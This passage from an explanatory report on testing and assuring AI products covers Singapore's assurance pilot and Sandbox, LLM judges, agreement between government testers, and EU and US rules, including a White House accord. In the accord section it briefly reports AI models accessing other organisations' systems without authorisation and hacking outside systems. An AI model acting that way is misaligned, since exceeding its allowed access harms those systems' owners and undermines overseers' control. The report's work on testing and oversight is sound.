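Most deployers wanted to know about accuracy, followed by compliance with industry rules and then harmful or offensive content. Improper disclosure of data, the retailer's main worry, ranked much lower. Some pairs of deployers and testers worked through a general catalogue of risks and rated each one for the product. Others, including Changi Airport and its testers, started from what would matter most to the company and its customers. This was often faster, but a company that does this may later have to justify what it left out.

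Testers then had to decide how to measure each risk. Many score an answer's "faithfulness" to its source documents, which can mean either that the documents support everything in the answer or only that they contradict nothing in it. If the support assistant promises delivery on Friday and the order record gives no date, the answer fails under the stricter meaning and passes under the looser one. The retailer therefore needs to know which meaning the tester used to interpret a faithfulness score.

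Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding suitable test data. Public benchmarks rarely suited the applications, except in tests for harmful content. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), which covers the testing of a health chatbot, concludes that fixed test sets can't capture how a real application behaves in its own context. Old records often needed new labels from experts. The insurer's tester, Verify AI, used an LLM to write questions from the documents that a road safety chatbot draws on. Guardrails AI invented types of passenger with help from Changi Airport's staff, then used an LLM to write many questions that those passengers might ask.

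These preparations left little time for testing. Many tests took 50 to 100 hours of work, spread over two to four weeks. Most testers ran only a few hundred cases, although two ran tens of thousands or more. Even if 300 cases produced no failures, the true failure rate could be about 1%, twice the retailer's limit.

### A hospital's medical summaries

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, built an application that reads reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples, extracts the main facts and recommends when to re-examine the patient. Its recommendations are meant to follow guidelines from a US medical task force. The hospital had been scoring the summaries with a ready-made metric and wanted a more reliable one, so that staff would not have to check every summary. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the consultancy SoftServe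 tested the application on about 100 anonymised reports from past patients.

SoftServe checked the facts and the recommendation separately. For each report, the hospital's experts supplied the correct recommendation and the correct values of eight facts, such as the number and size of the polyps. SoftServe used ordinary code to compare the application's answers with the experts' answers. It also turned the guidelines into code to check whether the application's recommendation followed from the facts it had extracted.

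The metric was accuracy, which is lower for whole reports than for single facts. If an application extracts each fact correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all eight facts right in about 92% of reports.

Checking the intermediate step showed that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after extracting a wrong fact, possibly because several criteria can lead to the same advice. A test of the recommendation alone would have counted these cases as successes, although the same misreading might change the advice for another patient. The test also had faults, because SoftServe's code did not cover some unusual cases.

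The work took the two teams about 30 hours, and the scores are confidential. The participants thought 100 reports were too few to represent the variety of real ones and suggested validating 1,000 to predict accuracy in use.

### A bank's emails to clients

Standard Chartered's application drafts emails to wealth management clients from their financial details, the output of a recommendation algorithm and the bank's market outlook. A relationship manager reviews each draft, much as the retailer's employees do with the support assistant. AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) describes the metrics that PwC used to test it:

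| Property | Metric |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Rates of invented statements and of statements that contradict the input data |
| Robustness | Cosine similarity between drafts written from the same inputs |
| Completeness, coherence and engagement | Share of the bank's requirements for each property that a draft meets |
| Internal compliance | Share of compliance requirements met, such as avoiding promises |

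To calculate cosine similarity, software turns each draft into a list of numbers that represents its content. If the two lists are *a* and *b*, the similarity is *a*·*b*/(|*a*||*b*|), which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for more similar drafts. It measures only consistency, so an application that made the same mistake every time would score very well. Two drafts that differ only in whether an investment "may" or "will" rise would probably also score close to 1, though only one makes a promise. The share of requirements met can mislead too, because a draft that meets nine out of ten scores 90% even if the one it breaks is the ban on promises.

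The bank supplied 20 invented clients and two drafts for each, and the two organisations then created more examples, including unusual ones. An LLM judged most of the properties, and human experts marked some of the same drafts as a check. PwC took the requirements from the application's system prompt, so the test could show whether the model followed the bank's instructions but not whether those instructions satisfied a regulator. The bank also generated the drafts and sent them to PwC, which apparently had to trust that they were a fair selection.

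PwC expected to spend about 520 hours and the bank about 100, while LLM fees were only a few hundred dollars. Contracts and internal risk reviews took considerable time before testing began. The case study ends with a disclaimer that its information should not be "used or relied upon for any other purpose" than the pilot, and neither organisation accepts liability for it. Assurance is meant to let outsiders rely on a conclusion, so the published case study doesn't provide assurance. PwC also wrote a confidential report for the bank, which might provide it.

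### Language models as judges

At least 13 of the 17 pairs used an LLM as a judge, usually together with human reviewers. People can't read every output of a large test, and simple code can't determine whether a summary is complete or a remark is offensive to a religious group. AI Verify Foundation recommends writing the judge's instructions carefully, comparing its verdicts extensively with those of human experts and watching for failures that could go unnoticed. Leigh Bates of PwC adds in the same report that a judge may be biased if it shares an underlying model with the application, although PwC had not observed this in its assessments.

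Testers can reduce the risk by using the LLM for a smaller part of the evaluation. AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) describes an assistant that writes up suspected cases of money laundering for investigators. The testing firm Resaro used an LLM to extract facts such as names, dates and amounts from 400 write-ups, then used code to compare them with the known facts. It measured precision (the share of extracted facts that are correct) and recall (the share of known facts that appear correctly). If a case has ten known facts and the write-up contains eight, six of them correct, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. The LLM can still extract a fact wrongly, but it no longer judges whether a write-up is good.

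Studies that compare LLM judges with people differ widely in their results. In the leakage study by the Korean and Singaporean institutes, human reviewers agreed with the judge on more than 95% of criteria. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, had 18 bilingual people label 3,000 outputs that GPT-4o had also labelled. It reports an average Cohen's kappa of 0.64. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. If two labellers each called 80% of outputs safe and the rest unsafe, they would agree on 68% by chance, and a kappa of 0.64 would mean they agreed on about 88%.

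The judges did much worse in UK AISI's 2025 *International joint testing exercise*, in which institutes from several countries tested AI agents in nine languages. One judge differed from human markers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages, the judges were more lenient than people because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. If people would pass 40% of an agent's runs and a judge disagrees on 23% of all runs, the judge's pass rate could be anywhere from 17% to 63%, depending on whether its mistakes are mostly strict or lenient. The higher agreement in the 2026 leakage study may reflect better judges, more specific criteria or both.

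High agreement can also be worthless when failures are rare. If the support assistant leaks in 0.5% of drafts, a judge that passes every draft agrees with a perfect human marker 99.5% of the time and catches no leaks. The retailer should therefore ask what share of planted leaks the judge caught.

### The Global AI Assurance Sandbox

In July 2025, AI Verify Foundation and IMDA replaced the pilot with a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the deployer and the tester keep the results confidential and publish limited details of their methods. Regulators may take part, usually as observers, but participants can refuse to involve them and should not expect certification from them. The organisers planned to pay part of the testing fees for some deployers. In July 2025, they listed improper data disclosure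 among the subjects on which they wanted more tests.

By May 2026, the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The total probably includes the pilot, because AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 case studies from 2025 and 13 from 2026. The new applications include a legal search tool, a chatbot that gives children emotional support and another that gives junior doctors clinical guidance. Vulcan tested a Thai company's internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Latin letters.

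AI Verify Foundation's *AI assurance reflections insights and readiness for 2026* reports that companies can't simply copy guardrails, the filters on an application's input and output, from one setting to another. A software company that sells its assistant in two countries may therefore need to test each version. The Sandbox has shown that outside testing is feasible in more industries and languages than the pilot covered. Outsiders never see the scores, so they can't tell whether the later applications were any safer.

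### An assurance process designed at Carnegie Mellon University

The tests in Singapore deliberately left out how companies had built their products. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a process that also examines this. They use "audit" for a check of a system's results, mostly after launch, and "assurance" for a broader and more constructive review throughout development. Accountants instead treat an audit as one way of providing assurance.

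Kim and colleagues set five requirements for an assurance process:

1. It examines both how people built the system and what the system does.
2. It covers every stage from the first idea to monitoring after launch, and everyone involved, including the people the system affects.
3. It gives assessors clear instructions.
4. It produces concrete recommendations.
5. Evidence shows that it is usable and effective.

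The assessor first identifies who holds each role, from leaders and developers to users, then interviews them and collects data, code and documents. A table of good practice helps the assessor grade each topic at one of four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for process and outcome. For example, a team that never considered how staff do the task today gets the lowest grade for that part of its process. The whole system also receives one of four overall ratings, one of which means that the assessor had too little access to evaluate it. A retailer would find that rating useful because the report would show a refusal to open the records.

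Two of the researchers tried the process on a private company's tool for tagging business documents and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. They also gave a ten-minute presentation to six experts from finance, the car industry and a non-profit, and asked for their opinions.

The interviews showed that the company had built its tagging tool partly because leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. One of its designers described "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool had no way to find out how it affected people. Staff turnover had also left gaps in both teams' knowledge. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations with limited resources seek assurance before they have spent much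 money and while the people who made the decisions are still there.

Most of the experts found the process comprehensive and expected professionals to learn it easily. One considered it too general, and another thought it less applicable to general-purpose AI. Some expected assessors to reach inconsistent judgements. A housing worker without a technical background struggled with the questions and doubted that people who needed housing would understand them at all. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with "subjecting themselves to third-party assurance".

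These findings give only weak support to the claim that the process works. Kim and colleagues collected no data on either system's outcomes, so they tried out only half of the first requirement. They revised the process after applying it to the tagging tool, which the company had already abandoned, and explaining a failure afterwards is easier than predicting one. They acknowledge that the evidence is exploratory. NIST and PwC, which sells AI assurance, helped to fund the work.

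### How far different testers agree

Participants in the Singapore pilot asked for standards under which two testers would get the same result for the same system. The international network of government AI institutes has measured how much testers' results can differ without such standards.

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the US, UK and Singaporean institutes ran the same public benchmarks on one open model, Llama 3.1 405B, in November 2024. For a set of school maths problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but their scores ranged from 89.9% to 96.4%. They shared their code and transcripts and traced the differences to the limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to the programs that extracted its final answers. Corrections raised Singapore's score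 from 89.9% to 96.2%, which means that about three-fifths of the model's apparent mistakes in Singapore's first result came from the test. A single tester might never have noticed these problems, because it would have had no other scores to compare with its own.

In the reading comprehension test, the institutes got different results because they made different reasonable choices. They measured the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. The US institute put extra work into its prompts and had the model reason step by step, and it measured 82.7. Singapore and the UK used basic instructions without step-by-step reasoning and measured 77.5 and 73.3, respectively. The US score is a better guide to what the model can do with expert help, while the lower scores are probably closer to what a casual user would get.

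| Test | Scores for the same model | Likely main cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems, 2024 | 89.9%, 94.8% and 96.4% | Answer extraction and length limits |
| Reading comprehension, 2024 | 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 | Prompts |
| Leakage tasks for agents, 2026 | 35.0% and 58.3% | Separately built test environments |

The gap of 23 percentage points in Baek and colleagues' leakage study suggests that agents are harder to test consistently than models that only answer questions, but three comparisons are too few to establish this.

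The network's second exercise, in February 2025, avoided such disagreements by giving most of the work to one institute. Singapore ran more than 6,000 translated prompts on two models in ten languages, and the other institutes checked the results in languages they knew. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), three runs in English and two in Japanese were consistent enough for the analysts to use a single run. This shows that Singapore could reproduce its own results, but another tester might have got different ones. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Kenya, which marked the Kiswahili answers, did not choose the models or measures and did not repeat the evaluation.

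The LLM judges did badly in the third exercise. The network published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore again ran the main tests for leaks and fraud, while France and Korea tried variations. Neither agent passed more than about 57% of the tasks in any language, whereas pass rates had reached about 99% in the earlier exercise on conversations. UK AISI cautions that the exercises used different models and topics.

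In a separate set of cybersecurity tasks, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia started from the same settings and changed them one at a time. Raising the temperature reduced one model's accuracy but barely affected the other's. Doubling the text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. The agents also encountered faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. They could have worked around these faults, but the tests may still have underestimated their abilities. If similar faults occurred in a leakage test, an agent that crashed before reaching the customer's file would appear safe.

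UK AISI (2026) presents the network's 2026 guide to automated evaluation as part of a shared effort to make evaluation more robust. The guide should remove some accidental differences in testing, but testers will still have to choose how much help to give a model.

### Repeat tests and later failures

These trials were not designed to find out whether outside testing makes products fail less often. They also did not compare schedules for renewing assurance, so they provide no evidence on whether quarterly tests are more useful than annual ones.

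Three deployers took part in both rounds of Singapore's programme, but none of them provides a before-and-after comparison. Changi General Hospital and the technology company NCS brought different applications the second time. Fourtitude, a Malaysian supplier of customer service chatbots, returned with a similar kind of product but a new tester and a focus on guardrails for particular countries. The Sandbox's entry rules may discourage repeat tests, because each application has to add something new to the organisers' knowledge.

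Some companies acted on what they learned. Months after its test, Standard Chartered was still working the lessons into its email application, according to IAPP's *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives*. But nobody has published failure rates from before and after those changes. The clearest before-and-after figures from any of these trials are Singapore's two maths scores, which reflect an improvement in the test rather than in the application being tested.

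Kim and colleagues say that properly assessing their process would need a randomised study over several years, comparing organisations that use it with ones that don't. The Sandbox could run a smaller version. Testers might examine applications from forty deployers, then give a random half their findings immediately and the other half theirs six months later. They would retest all forty applications before the second group saw its findings, using new test cases because a company can fix the exact failures in its report without fixing their cause.

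Such a study would need much larger tests than most in the pilot, because detecting a small fall in one application's leakage rate takes thousands of drafts before and after the change. Combining results from many applications would reduce the number of drafts needed from each. Testers would also have to report serious leaks to every deployer immediately, because they couldn't leave customers exposed for six months. Those early warnings would make the two groups more alike, so the study would probably underestimate how much outside testing helps.

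## What laws and agreements require

Governments have begun to ask for outside testing of AI products, although nobody has yet shown that it makes the products fail less often. The EU has binding rules for risky uses of AI and for the largest models. California and New York have passed laws on frontier developers, and the White House has obtained voluntary promises from six companies. Nearly all of these laws and agreements call for some kind of measurement, but far fewer call for a conclusion that an outsider such as the retailer could rely on.

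Most of these laws and agreements don't cover the support assistant itself, because drafting replies about late parcels doesn't legally count as a risky use and the software company doesn't train large models. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to a leaked phone number regardless of which system leaked it, and calls for companies to test their security measures regularly. But it sets no maximum leakage rate and doesn't require an outside tester. The newer AI rules help the retailer mainly by requiring the foundation model's developer to run certain tests and disclose certain information.

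### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are designed for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. If the software company adapted its assistant to rank job applicants, it would be selling a high-risk system.

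Before such a system goes on sale, its provider (the company that markets it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

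An independent assessor, called a notified body, takes part in two situations. Biometric systems need one unless the provider has fully applied the relevant European standards or specifications. AI in already regulated products follows the rules for the product, which involve a notified body for many medical devices. Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for a listed use and up to five for a regulated product, and the body periodically audits the provider's quality management system during that time. The model behind an application would change about nine times in four years at the faster of the two rates in Chauvin and colleagues' study of hosted models.

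The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider could therefore keep routine prompt edits outside the definition by describing them in its original documents. That is reasonable for edits that have little effect, but the provider is the first to judge which edits those are.

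After the sale, the provider must monitor the system throughout its life under a written plan and check that it still complies, for which ETSI's automated method is one option. The provider must report serious incidents to a national authority within 15 days, or within 10 days if somebody has died and 2 days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Authorities can demand the documentation and order the provider to correct or withdraw the system. Most breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Business customers receive instructions that state the accuracy the provider measured.

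Self-assessment under the Act goes further than an evaluation because the provider signs a conclusion against published criteria and is liable if that conclusion is wrong. However, it does not give the buyer an independent opinion. A buyer who wants one has to look for a certificate from a notified body, which most high-risk systems will not need.

Most of the duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An employer that buys a recruitment tool today can ask for a conformity assessment, but the Act doesn't yet require the vendor to have one.

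### General-purpose models in the EU

Separate rules for general-purpose models, like the one inside the support assistant, have applied since August 2025. Developers must generally give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

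A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail on how developers can comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a developer has to bring in qualified, independent external evaluators as well as running its own tests. It can go without them in two cases: if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Only a few hundred specialists were working full time on frontier evaluations at the start of 2026, so the second exception may matter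 in practice.

After launch, signatories also give some independent evaluators free access to the model and promise not to take legal action against those who follow the rules for safe testing. This covers part of what Klyman and colleagues found missing from developers' policies.

The developer includes the results in a report that it sends to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for general-purpose models, before release. It updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, and sooner if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The public sees a summary only if publishing it would help assess or reduce the risks.

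The Code calls for frequently updated results and outside involvement, but the outsiders mostly do evaluation, running tests and reporting what they find. The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it writes itself, and no independent party has to endorse that decision.

The Commission can challenge that conclusion. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model through its public interface or to its source code. If a model fails, the Commission can require the developer to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can impose fines on the same scale as for high-risk systems. But it may evaluate a model only when the documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk, for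 instance after a warning from its scientific panel, so a model that raises no such concerns may never be evaluated by the Commission.

### Voluntary testing by the US government

The US federal government has no comparable law. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) expanded its agreements with developers. These let the government evaluate models before release and assess them afterwards, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

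President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second channel, focused on hacking. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* quotes the order's plan for a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The results help determine which models count as "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the benchmarks, and the government manages a review window before release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access.

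Testing on a classified benchmark is evaluation, because the government both runs the test and relies on the result. Secrecy keeps the questions out of the models' training data. But the accountants' rules require users to have access to the criteria, so a good result on a classified benchmark can't give customers assurance. The benchmark also measures only hacking ability, and a model with modest hacking skills could still repeatedly leak phone numbers.

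The White House has kept the rest of the scheme private too. It announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete, but wouldn't say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies reviewing the framework.

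The order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permit requirements, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out. On paper, a developer could decline the test or release a model despite a poor result, so it is unclear what would happen to a model that does badly.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the programme isn't really voluntary when the government punishes companies that refuse its requests. In the same month as the order, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to remove them from public access. The think tank sees this as an implicit threat to every future frontier model. The administration might treat other companies differently, but the case shows that the government has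 strong powers outside the order, and a developer would be unwise to ignore them when deciding whether to submit a model.

There is still a good argument for having a government run this kind of test. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing facilities that no private company can replicate. A commercial tester can count leaked phone numbers but can't easily judge how much a model would help a foreign intelligence service.

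### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short document at the White House. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) carries a news agency's detailed account of the text, which is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The document begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and sets out four layers of controls and audits:

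1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same question.
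4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Recent incidents prompted the part about models entering other systems. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

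The third layer is the closest the US government has come to asking for assurance, because it calls for an outsider's view on whether a company's controls work. But the test is whether the controls operate as intended, and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company's control is to check a model's hacking skills once a year, and it does so every year, an auditor could truthfully say that the control operates as intended while thinking it hopelessly weak. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" leaves a second gap, because a company can choose an evaluator and never receive an auditor's conclusion.

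The accord doesn't say how often the outside assessment must be repeated. Its four layers are meant to give customers and the public confidence, but the reports go to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish them. A company that fails must correct the problem but faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

The first dates came on 3 December, after the administration's AI task force met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

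| By the end of | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | An in-house safety team, a contract with an outside auditor, and a published plan with dates for its technical controls |
| January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for the controls and, as a goal more than a firm promise, a compliance review by independent board members |

The December list includes SpaceX instead of xAI, which Elon Musk also runs. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

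Companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need the standards that the auditor will presumably use as criteria. An auditor hired that early could help draft the standards, but would later be judging its own work. The board committees are also likely to meet without much outside evidence. Even the lightest audit in Brundage and colleagues' scheme takes a few weeks to a few months, so an auditor hired on 31 December might have nothing to report by the end of January.

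The wording of the auditor's job has also changed. In September, the auditor was to assess whether a company's controls and monitoring worked. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". This may be loose drafting, but taken literally, it gives the auditor a task from the first layer, and a firm can't give an independent opinion on whether its own monitoring works.

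### The dispute over the accord

Desai, whose firm sells the kind of assessment the accord calls for, welcomes it but objects that it doesn't specify who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. In her example, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on controls it helped to design, and customers mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system. She also asks what happens when a developer disputes a serious finding, since the accord relies on that developer to fix the problem.

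The accord itself has the gap she describes. She proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on assessors' work. She adds that the requirements must stay affordable for smaller developers, a fair concern when even a basic frontier audit may cost several hundred thousand dollars.

Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects more broadly that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Better qualified auditors wouldn't solve this problem, because a narrow assignment would still limit what they could examine.

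The accord's defenders think self-regulation is the right approach. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" and compared the accord to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that trust and innovation don't conflict, because "safety is how trust is earned". On this view, developers have a commercial reason to seek honest audits, since customers won't buy products they distrust.

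That reason is strongest when customers can tell a good audit from a bad one, which the accord does little to help them do. Two other arguments seem better to me than Huang's, though the accord's supporters emphasize them less.

The first is speed. The companies agreed to hire auditors about three months after signing, while the EU's high-risk duties will start more than three years after the AI Act became law. The second is that the accord gives the outside auditor a route to the board. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find it harder to keep such warnings from a committee that hears directly from the auditor.

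Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the signatories, called the accord only "a start". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and according to the accord's text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now, however, the US is staying with self-regulation, as Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports.

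### State laws and the federal draft

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, review it every year and follow it. Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

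The law doesn't require the developer to hire outside evaluators, so the developer could report that none were involved and still comply. California's governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual third-party audits.

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. These rules give readers some reason to believe a developer's report, but the state would usually need a whistleblower or an incident to discover that the report was wrong.

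New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows a similar model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting safety incidents to 72 hours, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It doesn't require an independent audit either. Both laws concern disasters, such as an event that kills dozens of people, so neither would help the retailer learn about leaked phone numbers.

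The draft Great American AI Act would create a federal governance framework and temporarily preempt certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The draft comes from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, one from each party, and appeared in the same week as the June order, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It also covers independent verification, which could take US law beyond disclosure. Verification would amount to assurance only if outsiders could rely on the verifier's conclusion. If preemption suspended the state disclosure duties before any verifiers were ready, the public would know less than it does now.

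### Mandatory or voluntary

Whether a duty is mandatory has little to do with whether it produces assurance. The EU requires providers of most high-risk AI systems to assess themselves, while the White House only asks frontier developers to hire an outside assessor. A retailer that knows only that a check was required by law can't tell whether an independent party did it.

Legal requirements have three advantages over voluntary agreements. They bind companies that would rather not take part, so although Meta could refuse the Code of Practice, it can't opt out of the AI Act. They can also secure access, since the Commission may demand documents that a voluntary evaluator could only request. Finally, they attach consequences to failure, whereas nothing in the accord stops a company that receives a bad report from ending the auditor's contract and looking for another firm.

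The case for waiting to require assurance by law is that a law can only require an audit against criteria that already exist. If lawmakers require assurance too early, companies will buy whatever audit satisfies the law's wording, as seems to have happened with New York City's audits of hiring tools. There may also be too few competent testers to meet a sudden legal demand. Voluntary schemes such as Singapore's let testers try out methods before they become compulsory.

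But the signatories moved quickly partly because they left out the hard parts, including the criteria, the auditors' qualifications and the consequences of failure. Somebody will have to settle these before the audits mean much.

Legislators could sensibly start by making disclosure compulsory. They could require every developer that advertises an outside assessment to state who did it, who paid for it, which version the assessors examined, what criteria they used and what they left out. This requires no agreement on how to measure safety, and California's law already requires a little of this disclosure. Legislators could then require assurance on narrow claims, such as whether a company followed its own release rules, and add claims about how models behave as test methods become reliable. Supervisors with existing powers can move sooner in their own sectors, as APRA did with Australian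 banks.

None of this would give the retailer a leakage rate for the support assistant. It would still have to get one through its contract.

| Instrument | Who assesses | Criteria | How often | Who sees the result | If the result is bad | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk, self-assessed (from December 2027) | The provider | The Act's requirements | Before sale and after substantial modification, with monitoring throughout | Authorities; customers get accuracy figures | Correction, withdrawal or fines | A company's own declaration, plus evaluation |
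| EU AI Act, high-risk, notified body (from December 2027 or August 2028) | An independent body | The Act's requirements, and product law where it applies | Certificate of up to four or five years, with periodic audits | The provider and authorities; customers can see that a certificate exists | Loss of the certificate, withdrawal or fines | Assurance |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, usually with external evaluators | The developer's own risk limits | Before release, then at least every six months for the most capable models | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Commission orders or fines under the Act | Evaluation |
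| US order of June 2026 | The federal government | Classified cyber benchmarks | Before release | The government | No power in the order to block release | Evaluation |
| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator that the company hires | The company's own controls | No interval | The board committee | The company fixes the problem; no penalty | Assurance or evaluation, depending on whom the company hires |
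| California's SB 53 | The developer | Its own published framework | For each new or substantially modified model | The public and the state | Up to $1 million per violation of the law | Disclosure of evaluations |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | Its own published framework | For each new or substantially modified model | The public and the state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, per violation of the law | Disclosure of evaluations |

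## Standards for tests and for assurance

Before a law or a contract can demand assurance, somebody has to write the criteria, and for AI this work falls mostly to standards bodies. A standard can fix four different things:

- *The test method*: how the tester chooses tickets, how often it runs each one and how it recognises a leak.
- *The pass threshold*: the highest leakage rate that counts as acceptable.
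- *The assessor's conduct*: what skills and independence a tester needs, and how it reaches a decision.
- *The organisation's processes*: how the software company manages risks, approves changes and handles incidents.

Existing standards cover conduct and processes better than test methods. ISO/IEC 17025 and 17065 set rules for laboratories and certifiers, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets rules for how a company manages AI. Methods for testing generative AI exist mainly in drafts and voluntary guides, and hardly any standard sets a threshold for test results. One likely reason is that rules on conflicts of interest or record keeping carry over from other industries, while tests for problems such as leakage have to be newly developed.

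A certificate for processes, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, provides little evidence about a model's outputs. BSI, the UK's national standards body, offers that certification and language model testing as separate services. A retailer worried about leaks needs the testing.

### ISO/IEC 42119-8

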